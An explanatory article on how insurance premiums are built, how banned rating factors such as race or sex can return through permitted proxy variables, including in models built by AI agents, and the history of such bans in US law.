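# Insurance models built by AI agents and the return of prohibited rating factors through proxies

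## How insurance prices are built and which distinctions are forbidden

An insurance premium is the price a customer pays for an insurer's promise to cover certain losses during a set period. Insurers sort customers by characteristics that predict claims, such as a driver's age or the construction of a house, and charge more where they expect to pay out more. Actuaries, who set these prices, call these characteristics rating factors. Insurance law lets insurers choose most of their rating factors but forbids some, such as race and, in some places, sex or credit history.

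A trait whose use the law prohibits in this way is called a protected attribute. Insurers can easily remove it from a pricing model, but keeping out the information it carried is much harder because permitted variables often correlate with it. For example, neighbourhood may correlate with race, and shopping habits with sex. This difficulty is an old one that starts with how insurers set prices, and AI systems that build predictive models with little human direction have made it more pressing.

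### From past claims to a premium

A shopkeeper knows what a pair of shoes cost before selling it. An insurer learns the cost of a policy only after the policy has run its course, sometimes years after, so it has to estimate. Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, a standard text for trainee actuaries, split the estimate in two. Frequency is the number of claims per insured unit, for instance per car insured for one year. Severity is the average cost of a claim. In their example an insurer receives 100,000 claims on 2,000,000 insured units, a frequency of 5%, and pays out $300 million, a severity of $3,000. The product of the two is the "pure premium", the expected loss on one unit:

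pure premium = frequency × severity = 0.05 × $3,000 = $150

The price must also cover commissions, salaries, taxes and profit. Some of these grow with the premium, so the insurer adds the fixed expenses to the pure premium and then divides by the share of the premium left after variable expenses and profit. In a second example, Werner and Modlin start with a pure premium of $300, add $25 of fixed expenses, and assume that 25% of the premium goes to variable expenses and 10% to profit. The remaining 65% must cover $325, so the average rate is $325 / 0.65 = $500.

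That figure is the same for everybody. To vary it, the insurer sets a base premium for a customer at the "base level" of every rating factor, then multiplies it by a number for each factor on which the customer differs from that level. Suppose the base premium for a car is $500 and the driver is 22, had an accident last year and lives in a district with few claims. With illustrative multipliers, the calculation is as follows.

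| Rating factor | This driver | Multiplier | Premium so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base premium | | | $500 |
| Driver age | Under 25 | 1.60 | $800 |
| Accident history | One at-fault accident | 1.25 | $1,000 |
| Territory | Few claims | 0.90 | $900 |

A 40-year-old with a clean record in the same district would pay $500 × 0.90 = $450, half as much.

The multipliers usually come from a generalized linear model, or GLM. According to the R Street Institute, a US think tank, insurers introduced these models in the 1990s, and Goldburd, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating*, describe them as close to ubiquitous. Newer techniques have grown up around them: Chalk, Deacon and colleagues (2025), in *From GLMs to Comprehensive Insurance Pricing*, still begin with the GLM and then add methods from machine learning. In its usual form for pricing, the model is

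ln(μ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

where μ is the expected cost, the x's are the customer's characteristics and the β's are coefficients that software fits to past claims. Taking the exponential of both sides turns the sum into a product:

μ = e^β₀ × e^(β₁x₁) × e^(β₂x₂) × … × e^(βₚxₚ)

The first term is the base amount and each later term is a multiplier. In the table above, the 1.60 for young drivers corresponds to a coefficient of 0.47, since e^0.47 is about 1.60. Goldburd and colleagues give two practical reasons for multiplying rather than adding. First, multiplying positive numbers never produces a negative premium, whereas adding terms can. Second, a 10% surcharge for a traffic violation makes sense at any price level, whereas a flat $500 would be mild on a $10,000 premium and severe on a $1,000 one.

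A GLM fits all its coefficients together, which matters a good deal for forbidden factors. Werner and Modlin show what happens when an actuary estimates one factor in isolation. In their invented book of home insurance, homes in Territory 1 truly cost 0.63 times as much to insure as comparable homes in Territory 2. A plain comparison of average losses gives 0.75 because expensive homes cluster in Territory 1, so the territory multiplier picks up part of the effect of home value. An analysis with both variables can separate the two effects, but if home value is left out, the territory multiplier again picks up part of its effect.

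### Why insurers separate risks at all

An insurer could charge everyone the average and still balance its books if nobody left, but the customers it overcharges have a reason to leave. When they do, it is called adverse selection. Werner and Modlin illustrate this with a market of two companies. Each starts with 25,000 high-risk customers, who cost $230 a year each, and 25,000 low-risk customers, who cost $130. "Simple Company" charges everyone $180, while "Refined Company" charges each group its own cost. One customer in ten shops around at renewal and takes the cheaper offer.

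After one round of renewals, Simple Company has 27,500 high-risk customers and 22,500 low-risk ones, and it is $250,000 short. It raises its price to $185, which makes it an even worse bargain for low-risk customers. By the fifth year it charges $197.20, has only 14,762 low-risk customers left, and is still losing money. In real markets, the pace varies with how much customers know and care about rival prices, and a regulator who is slow to approve rate increases can deepen the losses.

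The same mechanism rewards the first company to find a useful distinction. Motorcycle insurers once ignored the rider's age. The first ones to charge young riders more could cut prices for adults without losing revenue, and they drew profitable adult customers away from competitors. Premiums that follow risk also benefit the public by giving customers a reason to reduce their risk. Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz (2014) write in *Understanding Insurance Antidiscrimination Laws* that society lets insurers discriminate so that they can create this incentive and charge different groups according to their risks.

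A legal ban on a rating factor binds both companies in the two-company story, so Refined Company cannot use that factor to undercut its rival. Where insurance is voluntary, low-risk customers can still stop buying it, and the American Academy of Actuaries warns in *Discrimination* (2024) that this can lead to a "death spiral" in which prices rise until only the highest risks still buy. Where insurance is compulsory, the Academy worries that insurers may offer less of it. But a ban does not remove the motorcycle insurers' reward. A company that finds a permitted variable separating the same two groups can still win the low-risk customers, even without knowing why the variable works.

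### Why the law bars some distinctions that predict cost

In insurance, "discrimination" is often a neutral word for telling risks apart. Most US states require rates to be "not excessive, not inadequate, and not unfairly discriminatory", where "unfairly" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. The American Academy of Actuaries considers a distinction unfair when it has no connection with the risk of loss. A distinction is fair in this sense if it has actuarial justification, meaning evidence that a difference in premium reflects a difference in expected cost.

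Legislatures then make exceptions, barring factors whose social harm they judge to outweigh their predictive value. Werner and Modlin's social criteria for a rating factor include whether high-risk people could still afford cover, whether the factor plausibly causes losses, whether customers can control it, and whether collecting it invades their privacy. A sump pump easily passes because it plainly prevents water damage and a homeowner can install one. Age and race fail the control criterion because nobody can choose or change them.

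If such a ban requires men and women with different expected losses to pay the same premium, one group pays more than it costs to insure and the other pays less. Leong, Moncher and Jordan (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Navigating Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, grant that this can look unfair to an actuary, but conclude that fairness "is for society to decide". That conclusion is reasonable, because claims data can measure the size of the transfer between the two groups but cannot show whether it is acceptable.

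Societies differ on which factors insurers may use, and the same society may set different rules for car and health insurance. Auto insurers may usually use age but not race. In US health insurance, the Affordable Care Act, a 2010 federal statute, limits the ratio between age-based premiums to three to one, with a 21-year-old as the baseline. Some US states allow car insurers to use sex and others forbid it, while the European Union has required unisex premiums since December 2012, as *Antidiscrimination Insurance Pricing* recounts. California, Hawaii, Maryland, Michigan and Massachusetts prohibit or limit the use of credit scores, according to the R Street Institute. Some states forbid a variable in the pricing formula but allow insurers to use it in deciding whom to accept.

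Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz (2012) surveyed US state law in *Understanding Insurance Anti-Discrimination Laws* and found that a surprising number of jurisdictions had no statute restricting insurers' use of race, national origin or religion. Even so, insurers often have no data on race. Some states forbid them to collect it, and according to the American Academy of Actuaries, many insurers consider collecting it discriminatory in itself.

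### Three kinds of discrimination

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. An auto insurer would be doing this if it put a column for sex into its GLM and charged men 1.10 times the base premium in a state that bars sex as a factor. The insurer could end this disparate treatment by deleting the column.

Disparate impact arises when a neutral rule falls disproportionately hard on a protected group. Some fields of law, including employment law, prohibit it unless the rule is justified. The American Academy of Actuaries gives the example of driving records, which auto insurers have used for decades. A 2016 study of 14 years of traffic data from North Carolina found that police were 63% more likely to stop Black drivers than white drivers, although Black drivers drove less. Adjusting for time on the road raised the figure to 95%. The Academy infers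 that a Black driver will tend to have more recorded violations than a white driver of similar risk, and so pay more. The inference is plausible, but the study did not measure the effect on premiums.

A proxy is a permitted variable, or a combination of them, that carries information about a protected attribute. In an influential definition, the law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) say that a practice with a disparate impact is proxy discrimination when it is useful because it correlates with the forbidden trait. Prince (2020) gives an example from auto insurance in *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*. Purchases at a men's clothing store may predict claims, but only because they indicate that the driver is a man, so they would not help an insurer predict claims among men alone.

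Driving records are a less clear-cut case. Whether someone gets a speeding ticket depends on both how they drive and where the police are looking, so a single multiplier may mix real information about risk with information about race. Most disputed rating factors are mixed in this way. It therefore makes sense to speak of proxy discrimination whenever a permitted variable gets some or all of its weight from standing in for a protected attribute.

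Definitions also differ on intent. The American Academy of Actuaries places deliberate use of a proxy under disparate treatment and accidental use under disparate impact. Huang (2026), in *When algorithms set your premium*, reports a definition from actuaries at a June 2026 workshop that requires no intent, only that a neutral variable stand in statistically for the protected trait. The difference matters once software chooses the variables, because a court or regulator looking for a person who meant to discriminate may find nobody.

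### Handing the model to an agent

A model-building agent is an AI system that takes data and a goal, then writes, runs and revises the code for a predictive model by itself. *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the user supplies raw data and a task in plain language. The agent tries one version of the model after another, guided by how well each predicts outcomes in data held back from the fitting, and returns the version with the best score. In *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026), a team of agents prepared the data for an insurance risk model, then built and reviewed the model, which matched the accuracy of a baseline model.

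Suppose an insurer deletes the forbidden column and tells an agent to predict losses as well as it can. With ordinary models, insurers already commonly leave out the sensitive variable, or never collect it, and argue that the output must therefore be unbiased. *Antidiscrimination Insurance Pricing* disputes this argument. So do Prince and Schwarcz, who argue in a passage quoted in *Private Again* (2026) that a sophisticated model will "identify and use any available data that even partially proxies for" the missing trait. Huang reports that at the June 2026 workshop, Schwarcz called this inevitable whenever the trait predicts cost.

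Calling the return of a forbidden distinction "inevitable" assumes that the permitted data contain some trace of the trait. An insurer's files usually do, because they include addresses, vehicles and occupations. The agent's instruction gives it no reason to ignore that trace. A variable that predicts claims because it reflects sex can raise the score as much as one that predicts them because it reflects careful driving, so removing the column for sex does not prevent the distinction from returning when accuracy is the only goal.

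## How a permitted variable comes to stand in for a forbidden one

A deleted column can return through ordinary averaging. An invented insurer with two postal zones and one protected attribute is enough to show how. Suppose that a customer's expected yearly cost, in dollars, is

expected cost = 400 + 40x + 100d

where x is 1 in zone 1 and 0 in zone 0, and d is 1 for members of a protected group and 0 for everyone else. Living in zone 1 adds $40, perhaps because the streets are busier, and belonging to the group adds $100. Half the customers live in each zone. The group makes up 80% of the customers in zone 1 and 20% of those in zone 0. The law forbids pricing on d, so the insurer deletes it and fits a model to x alone.

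### Omitted-variable bias

When zone is the only input, the most accurate model sets each zone's price at its average cost. That price is 0.8 × $540 + 0.2 × $440 = $520 in zone 1 and 0.2 × $500 + 0.8 × $400 = $420 in zone 0. These are blind prices, meaning prices from a model fitted without the protected attribute.

| | Cost of a non-member | Cost of a member | Members' share of the zone | Blind price |
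|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone 0 | $400 | $500 | 20% | $420 |
| Zone 1 | $440 | $540 | 80% | $520 |

The blind prices for the two zones differ by $100, but a customer who moves from zone 0 to zone 1 becomes only $40 more expensive to insure. The other $60 comes from group membership. The share of members is 60 percentage points higher in zone 1 and each member costs $100 more to insure, which adds 0.60 × $100 = $60 to the zone's coefficient.

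Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. To derive it in general, write the expected cost as a + bx + gd. Among customers with a given x, the average of d is simply the group's share, P(d=1 | x), so their average cost is

a + bx + g × P(d=1 | x)

Subtracting the average for x = 0 from the average for x = 1 gives the difference that a model without d will find:

b + g × [P(d=1 | x=1) − P(d=1 | x=0)]

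Here b is the variable's own effect, and everything after it is the bias. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, apply this reasoning to contentious variables such as zip codes and credit scores. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) likewise treats proxy discrimination as a special case of omitted-variable bias. Werner and Modlin's territory multiplier was biased in the same way when the actuary left out home value. That actuary can put home value back into the price, but the law bars the insurer from doing the same with d.

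A GLM with zone as its only factor would give zone 1 a multiplier of 520/420, or about 1.24. The zone's own effect is only 1.10 for non-members (440/400) and 1.08 for members (540/500).

Everyone in zone 1 pays the borrowed $60, whether or not they belong to the group. A non-member there pays $520 for cover that costs the insurer $440, while a member in zone 0 pays $420 for cover that costs $500. Averaged over both zones, members pay $500 and non-members $440. If the insurer had priced on d openly, the averages would have been $532 and $408. Deleting the column therefore cuts the gap between the groups from $124 to $60, and $36 of the remaining gap comes from the borrowed amount.

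Prices that differed only by the $40 that the zone itself adds to expected cost would be less accurate than the blind prices. Charging $450 in zone 0 and $490 in zone 1 would bring in the same total, but the average squared distance between price and expected cost would be 2,500, against 1,600 for the blind prices. An agent that keeps whichever version predicts best will keep the blind prices.

### The guess inside a blind price

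Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, write the blind price in a form that makes the borrowing visible. For an attribute with a finite number of values it reads

μ(x) = Σ_d μ(x, d) × P(d | x)

Here μ(x, d) is the expected cost of a customer with permitted characteristics x and protected attribute d, and P(d | x) is the probability that a customer with characteristics x has attribute d. The sum runs over the values of d. P(d | x) is in effect a guess at the protected attribute, and the formula uses it to weight each group's expected cost. For zone 1 the formula gives $440 × 0.2 + $540 × 0.8, which is again $520.

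The guess is implicit. The insurer never calculates the 0.8 and may hold no data on the group, but 80% of the customers behind zone 1's past claims were members, so the zone's average cost already reflects that share. The formula follows from the arithmetic of averages, so it applies to any model that estimates average cost well, whether a GLM or a neural network.

Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the point with an invented health portfolio in which 85% of smokers but only 30% of non-smokers are women. Among both smokers and non-smokers, women claim more often than men.

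| Claims per person per year | Women | Men | Both, with sex ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 |
| Difference | 0.027 | 0.007 | 0.053 |

With sex ignored, smoking appears to add 0.053 claims a year, which is twice the difference between smokers and non-smokers among women and about seven times the difference among men. Smoking has an effect of its own here, but much of its apparent effect arises because most smokers here are women.

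A permitted variable with many values works the same way. *What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a second invented health portfolio, in which women average 35 years of age and men 45, and women have extra costs between the ages of 20 and 40 because of possible pregnancy. At age 25, a woman's expected cost is 45 and a man's is 15. About 82% of customers of that age are women, so the blind price, which depends only on age, is about 39.5 for both sexes, close to the woman's cost. By 55 the proportions have reversed, and the blind price is close to the men's cost.

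Borrowing can also hide a real difference in risk. If the protected group in the postal example made up 80% of zone 0 and 20% of zone 1, the blind prices would be $480 in zone 0 and $460 in zone 1. Zone 1 would be cheaper despite its busier streets. Proxy discrimination therefore describes how a price comes about, whether or not it raises the price for the protected group.

*What is fair?* defines this exactly by comparing two insurers whose customers cost the same for given x and d, with the same overall mix of permitted characteristics and the same overall share of each group. The insurers differ only in how the groups are spread across the permitted characteristics. A pricing rule avoids proxy discrimination if it gives any customer the same price at both. Blind pricing fails this test. If the group made up half of each zone, a customer in zone 1 would pay $490, which is $30 less than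 at the first insurer, only because of who else in the zone has bought a policy.

### Proxies and mere correlates

How much of a permitted variable's weight comes from standing in for the forbidden one depends on why the permitted variable predicts cost. The postal zone example can illustrate each possibility if we change the cost formula and keep the customers in the same zones.

| What the zone does | Expected cost | Blind price, zone 0 | Blind price, zone 1 | Own effect | Borrowed |
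|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts only through the group | 400 + 100d | $420 | $480 | $0 | $60 |
| Predicts partly through the group | 400 + 40x + 100d | $420 | $520 | $40 | $60 |
| Merely correlates with the group | 400 + 40x | $400 | $440 | $40 | $0 |

Lindholm and colleagues suggest native language as an example of a variable that predicts claims only through group membership. Where only one ethnic group speaks a certain language, speaking it does little to cause claims, and including it in the model mostly brings ethnicity into the price. Diabetes is their example of a variable that predicts claims both directly and through the group, because it raises medical costs and is more common in some ethnic groups. Dropping diabetes from the model would remove the predictive power that comes from ethnicity, but it would also remove real medical information.

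A permitted variable can be strongly correlated with a protected attribute without acting as a proxy for it. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022), by Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, gives an example with two permitted variables, whose correlations with the protected attribute are 0.1 and 0.9. Expected cost depends only on the first. A price calculated without the protected attribute therefore equals the first variable exactly, and the second has no influence on it. A high correlation shows that a variable could serve as a proxy, but it will not act as one if the protected attribute itself would not improve the model's prediction.

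A variable may be a proxy for one protected attribute and merely correlate with another. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to testing for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because it indicates a family history of those cancers, so it is a proxy for genetic information. It also correlates with race, but would probably predict claims just as well in a model that controlled for race. Black customers would still bear more of the surcharge, which is a disparate impact without proxy discrimination by race. In the table's last row, members of the protected group also pay $24 more on average than non-members, though none of the difference comes from the variable standing in for group membership.

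Some definitions would still count that last row as proxy use. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, look for a part of the model that correlates closely with the protected attribute and also influences the output. The postal zone has a correlation of 0.6 with group membership and moves the price by $40, so it could qualify, depending on how close a correlation is required. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, distinguishes a variable's capacity to reveal the protected attribute, the model's use of that variable, and whether the capacity is the reason for the use. He places Prince and Schwarcz's definition in the third category. Their definition suits insurance better, because nearly every useful rating factor correlates with some protected attribute. But it is harder to apply, because claims by zone alone show only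 the total gap of $60, $100 or $40, not how much of it is borrowed. Detecting the borrowed part requires some information about d.

Even that information is not always enough. If every customer in zone 1 belonged to the group and nobody in zone 0 did, no comparison within a zone could separate the $40 from the $100. Lindholm and colleagues meet this problem with a customer whose education is "girls' college", because there are no men's claims to compare with hers. The fitting method can also make it hard to tell which variable is the proxy. Tschantz describes two identical variables that predict an outcome equally well. Ridge regression, which discourages large coefficients, gives each a weight of 0.5, but gives either one a weight of 1 if the other is missing. By that measure, each is a proxy for the other, and only knowledge of the subject can show which one matters.

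### Simple and complex proxies

A simple proxy is a single variable, such as a postal zone or a first name. A complex proxy is a set of variables that together reveal the protected attribute, although each may look harmless alone.

Several variables that each correlate weakly with membership in a protected group can together predict it well. Suppose that the group makes up half of an insurer's customers, and that 60% of members but only 40% of non-members buy a certain product. A purchase raises the probability of membership from 50% to 60%. Now suppose the insurer has records for ten such products, and that purchases are independent of one another among members and among non-members. A customer who bought eight of the ten has about a 92% probability of being a member. An actuary who checked the ten columns one by one would find only a modest correlation in each.

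Two variables together can identify members of a group even when neither reveals anything alone. If members own either a dog or a garden but never both, while non-members own both or neither, each item can be equally common in the two groups, yet the two together identify every member. A GLM that gives the dog and the garden one multiplier each cannot use this pattern, but it can if someone adds a multiplier for the combination. Many machine-learning models find such combinations without anyone specifying them.

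*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes two real cases. The US retailer Target reportedly built a pregnancy score from purchases of about 25 products, and in a 2009 study, Jernigan and Mistree predicted the sexual orientation of male Facebook users from the share of their friends who identified as gay. The legal scholars Barocas and Selbst call such traces "redundant encodings" because the remaining data still contain the attribute that someone removed.

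Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, trained classifiers to predict a protected attribute from all the other columns in seven data sets that fairness researchers often use, none of them from insurance. They scored each classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.93 for sex in a data set on incomes and 0.98 for ethnicity in a data set on crime rates, but only 0.68 for ethnicity in an employment data set. The strength of a complex proxy evidently varies a great deal with which columns are on file.

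They then showed that strong proxies can carry a bias into a model that never receives the protected attribute. In the income training data, they relabelled high-earning women as low earners, then tested the models on unaltered data. Before the relabelling, a model's rate of recognising high earners was 8 percentage points higher for men than for women. When they relabelled all the high-earning women, the gap grew to 55 points. The models had no column for sex, so the false labels could affect women in particular only through the other columns. Removing the columns that revealed the most about sex, one at a time, weakened the effect. In the employment data, where the proxies were weak, the same kind of relabelling moved the gap between ethnic groups from 5 points to 9, which was not statistically significant.

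Proxies can carry errors in an insurer's data into its prices, as well as real differences in risk. If claims handlers had wrongly recorded members of one group as at fault more often than others, a model trained without data on group membership could still charge that group more.

### When better models recover the trait

The $100 effect in the postal example was an assumption. Prince and Schwarcz ask when a forbidden trait really has such an effect, and argue that in those cases a good enough model will recover the effect even if nobody intends it to. Removing an obvious proxy, such as zip code, leaves less obvious ones, which improve as the insurer gets more data and better models. Prince and Schwarcz accept that the discrimination may become intentional once someone knows about it and keeps using the algorithm.

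Their claim of inevitability covers only traits they call "directly predictive", meaning that no permitted data available to the model capture the trait's predictive power more directly. The clearest case is the gene for Huntington's disease, because people with enough repeats of a certain DNA sequence essentially always develop the disease. A model without access to genetic test results could use family history or visits to a support group's website instead. In car insurance, sex is an example because the underlying cause is hard to measure. Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and insurers have traditionally had no good record of how carefully people drive.

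Prince and Schwarcz contrast these with a trait that predicts only because the data lack something measurable. An employer that needs tall workers but has not recorded height might end up with a model that infers sex from Netflix viewing habits, since men are taller on average. Once the employer records height, neither sex nor its proxy improves the prediction. They consider this sort of proxy discrimination possible but "hardly inevitable", and expect it to become rarer as data improve.

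Lindholm and colleagues prove in *What is fair?* that a blind price involves material proxy discrimination only if, for some customers, the permitted data change the probability of having the protected attribute and the attribute still changes expected cost once those data are known. In the postal example, the blind-price formula gives the borrowed amount as the product of these two effects, 0.60 × $100, so it is zero if either effect is zero. If the group's share differed by only 5 percentage points between the zones, the borrowed amount would be $5 on a premium of about $450, which a model fitted to a few thousand policies could easily fail to detect. Prince and Schwarcz's argument establishes that there is pressure towards a proxy, but how much the proxy changes premiums depends on the data.

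More data can push that amount in either direction. Extra columns sharpen the guess at the protected attribute, as the ten products did, but they may also measure the real cause and leave the attribute with nothing to add. Suppose the group's extra $100 arises entirely from night driving, which costs $200 a year and is a habit of 75% of members and 25% of non-members in both zones. The cost formula is then

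expected cost = 350 + 40x + 200n

where n is 1 for people who drive at night. Without n, the blind prices are still $520 and $420. Once a tracking device in the car records n, the zone's effect falls to its own $40 and nothing is borrowed. Lindholm and colleagues give a similar example, in which such driving data make sex superfluous for predicting car claims. They offer it as a supposition, and if the device measures driving habits poorly, sex will keep some predictive power for other variables to pick up.

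Adding night driving, the cause of the risk, to the model stops the permitted variable from acting as a proxy but widens the gap between the groups' prices. Members now pay $532 on average and non-members $408. The $124 gap is twice the gap under the blind prices and exactly what open pricing on d would have produced. This complicates the argument of Prince and Schwarcz, who object to proxy discrimination largely because it restores the outcomes that a ban was meant to prevent, since here better data remove the proxy but fully restore the outcome. A legislature may accept this result if it wants insurers to charge for conduct instead of group membership, but it will not if it wants the groups to pay similar premiums.

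Most traits fall between the gene for Huntington's disease and the missing record of height. In life insurance, Prince and Schwarcz point out that women probably live longer than men because of differences in smoking and hazardous work, which an insurer could record, as well as social influences that are hard to quantify and biological ones such as hormones. Data on smoking and work would shrink the part of the difference that only sex can explain. A model could still capture the rest by inferring sex from names, purchases or social-media activity, and the more of this data an insurer holds, the more accurate the inference can be.

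## Bans on named factors and what followed them

Since the 1880s, legislatures, courts and regulators have repeatedly banned insurers from using particular rating factors. Because of omitted-variable bias, the remaining factors that are correlated with a banned one should pick up part of its effect. But insurers can also respond outside the pricing formula, by changing whom they sell to or what they pay their salespeople. They mostly did this after the earliest bans, which concerned race in life insurance.

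### Race in life insurance

In the 1870s, US companies such as Prudential and Metropolitan Life began selling "industrial" life insurance, small policies that paid for a worker's last illness and burial. Agents collected premiums of a few cents a week at customers' homes. *Ending Jim Crow Life Insurance Rates* (Heen, 2009) recounts that Black and white customers at first paid the same. In March 1881, Prudential cut the benefit for Black adults by a third without lowering the premium, so each dollar of coverage cost them 50% more. It also raised the premium for Black children to five cents a week. Metropolitan made the same one-third cut for Black customers later that year. Both companies cited higher death rates among Black people as the reason.

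In 1884, Massachusetts barred insurers from setting different premiums or benefits by race. Legislators anticipated that insurers might turn Black applicants away instead, so they required any insurer that did so to provide, on request, a doctor's certificate that the refusal was based only on the applicant's health and life expectancy. Three years later they also voided any clause that made a Black policyholder accept less than the full payout. Connecticut, Ohio, New York, Michigan, Minnesota and New Jersey passed similar laws between 1887 and 1902.

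These laws governed what companies charged but did not require them to seek business. Most companies told their agents in those states to stop soliciting Black customers. Prudential stopped soliciting them anywhere, although its statistician wrote in 1900 that it still accepted Black applicants at ordinary rates. People whom agents never approached had no refusal to contest, so the doctor's certificate was of little use to them.

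Metropolitan went on selling to Black customers at higher rates where the law allowed, and required each of them to have a full medical examination. In 1894 it decided that this screening made the higher rates unnecessary, charged Black and white customers the same, and resumed soliciting in the states with bans. In 1907 new mortality tables again showed a large difference by race, and the company introduced separate "standard" and "substandard" plans. Black customers who were issued a standard policy paid the same premium as white customers, but the company paid agents no commission on those sales, so agents had no financial reason to make them.

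The effect of withholding commissions may have been large. According to an expert witness for the insurer John Hancock, whose report Heen cites, the company never had separate rates by race. But until about 1953 it did not solicit Black customers or pay commissions on their policies. It sold them about 150,000 industrial policies in the seven decades before 1953, and about 400,000 between then and 1967. Rising incomes probably explain some of the increase. A review of John Hancock's rate tables alone would have found no discrimination in either period.

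The industrial insurers presented race-based rates as a consequence of death rates, yet they charged men and women the same despite comparable differences in mortality. In Metropolitan's own figures for 1911 to 1916, Black men aged 35 to 44 died at a rate 20% above that of white men, while white men died at a rate 72% above that of white women. At ages 25 to 34, the two differences were 54% and 38%, respectively. Heen concludes that the insurers treated white men as the norm for standard prices. Mortality data could have supported pricing by sex as well as by race, so the data alone cannot explain why the companies chose race.

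Metropolitan ended its substandard plans for new customers in 1948. In the early 1960s, an industry committee and the state regulators replaced separate mortality tables with a single one, based on the mortality of white customers at eighteen companies. They added a margin that allowed, among other things, for the racial mix of each company's business. Death rates still differed by race, but the industry now spread the extra cost over all policyholders instead of assigning it to Black ones. Falling mortality in both groups made this easier because companies could equalise rates while reducing everyone's. Heen attributes the change mainly to the discrediting of biological theories of race after the Second World War and to pressure from the civil rights movement. She judges that legislation and litigation had done little to alter the industry's practice.

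Ending race-based rates for new policies did not change the old ones. In a 1988 survey of 2,753 life insurers, 52 said they had at some time charged by race, and 22 of those were still collecting race-based premiums. American General agreed in 2000 to pay $206 million, mainly to Black policyholders in five Southern states and their heirs. Some of the policyholders were still paying up to a third more than white customers that year. Metropolitan, by then called MetLife, settled a similar suit in 2002 after setting aside $250 million. John Hancock settled for $24.4 million in 2009 over the lower-grade policies it had allegedly offered Black customers before 1959.

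More recent evidence on state laws is consistent with Heen's history. Gale, Logue and colleagues (2022), in *Racial Discrimination in Life Insurance*, compared states with strong and weak anti-discrimination laws and found no difference in how likely Black people were to buy life insurance relative to white people. Total coverage was about 3 percentage points lower in the states with strong laws, which they attribute to stricter regulation generally. They measured who had coverage, so their result does not show whether the laws affected what Black customers paid. Some places had no such law. In *Guidry v. Pellerin Life Insurance Company* (2005), decided when the product at issue had almost disappeared, a court held that nothing prohibited a life insurer from using race to decide whom to accept, as McGlamery (2009) recounts in *Race Based Underwriting and the Death of Burial Insurance*.

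### Sex and workplace pensions

Sex remained a common rating factor while insurers were giving up race. The first major US rulings against its use came from employment law. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power required women to contribute almost 15% more to its pension fund than men with the same pay, because women live longer on average and so collect benefits for longer. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that this violated the federal ban on sex discrimination in employment.

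The department argued that it was distinguishing by length of life, not by sex. Nobody could observe lifespan in advance, so the department used sex as a proxy. The Court accepted that women live longer than men on average, but answered that many women do not live as long as the average man and that the department had used only sex to predict who would.

*Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983) extended the rule from contributions to benefits. Arizona offered its employees a choice of retirement annuities, which pay a fixed sum every month for life, but every company it had selected used separate tables for men and women. The same savings would buy about $354 a month for a man of 65 and about $320 for a woman of 65. The Court held the employer responsible even though private companies had set the terms.

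Both rulings applied only to employers. In *Manhart* the Court noted that an employer could lawfully give each retiree an equal sum to buy an annuity on the open market. A woman could then still receive less each month than a man with the same savings, because insurers on that market could price by sex. When Heen wrote in 2009, pricing by sex was still common outside employment. In *Nondiscrimination in Insurance* (Heen, 2014), she proposed a federal statute to ban pricing by sex, race, colour, religion and national origin in all insurance.

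### Montana's unisex law and its repeal

Montana became the first US state to bar insurers from pricing by sex when it passed a "unisex" law in 1983, according to Sommers-Flanagan and Glanz in *Litigating Sex-Based Discrimination in Insurance*. The law took effect in 1985, applied to every line of insurance, and also barred pricing by marital status. Six other states later barred pricing by sex, but only for auto insurance.

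Montana repealed its ban in April 2021. *House Bill No. 379* (Montana Legislature, 2021) declares that using actuarial tables based on sex or marital status is not discriminatory, except where federal law prohibits it. Downing (2021), the state's insurance commissioner, argued for the repeal in *House Bill 379*, saying that the ban had artificially raised premiums for women, particularly in life and auto insurance, and that more insurers would now compete in Montana.

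The repeal shows what insurers do when they can use a forbidden factor again, which most bans do not reveal. A year later, the Consumer Federation of America (2022), an advocacy group, obtained prices from four major auto insurers for men and women who were otherwise identical. Two insurers charged women more, one charged men more and one charged both the same. The difference reached $230 a year for the minimum state-required cover.

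Three of the four insurers had therefore begun to price by sex within a year. They would have gained little by adding it if the permitted variables had already reproduced its whole effect. This suggests that the old ban had kept at least some of that effect out of prices, though a national insurer may simply have switched Montana to the pricing plan it used elsewhere.

The direction of the differences also counts against Downing's prediction, at least for these car policies. The group did not test life insurance, where women usually pay less because they live longer. Montana's regulator requires insurers to show that separate rates for men and women are actuarially justified, as KTVH reported in *Montana law allowing marriage, sex to factor into insurance rates challenged*. An insurer that charges men more and another that charges women more could both pass that test, because each relies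 on its own claims. An insurer that records mileage, for instance, may find a different effect of sex from one that does not.

Sommers-Flanagan and Glanz's law firm challenged the repeal in court. By March 2026, a district judge had upheld the part that lets insurers consider marital status, rejecting the argument that it violates the state constitution, according to Business Insurance's *For better premiums or worse* (2026).

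### The European ban on pricing by sex

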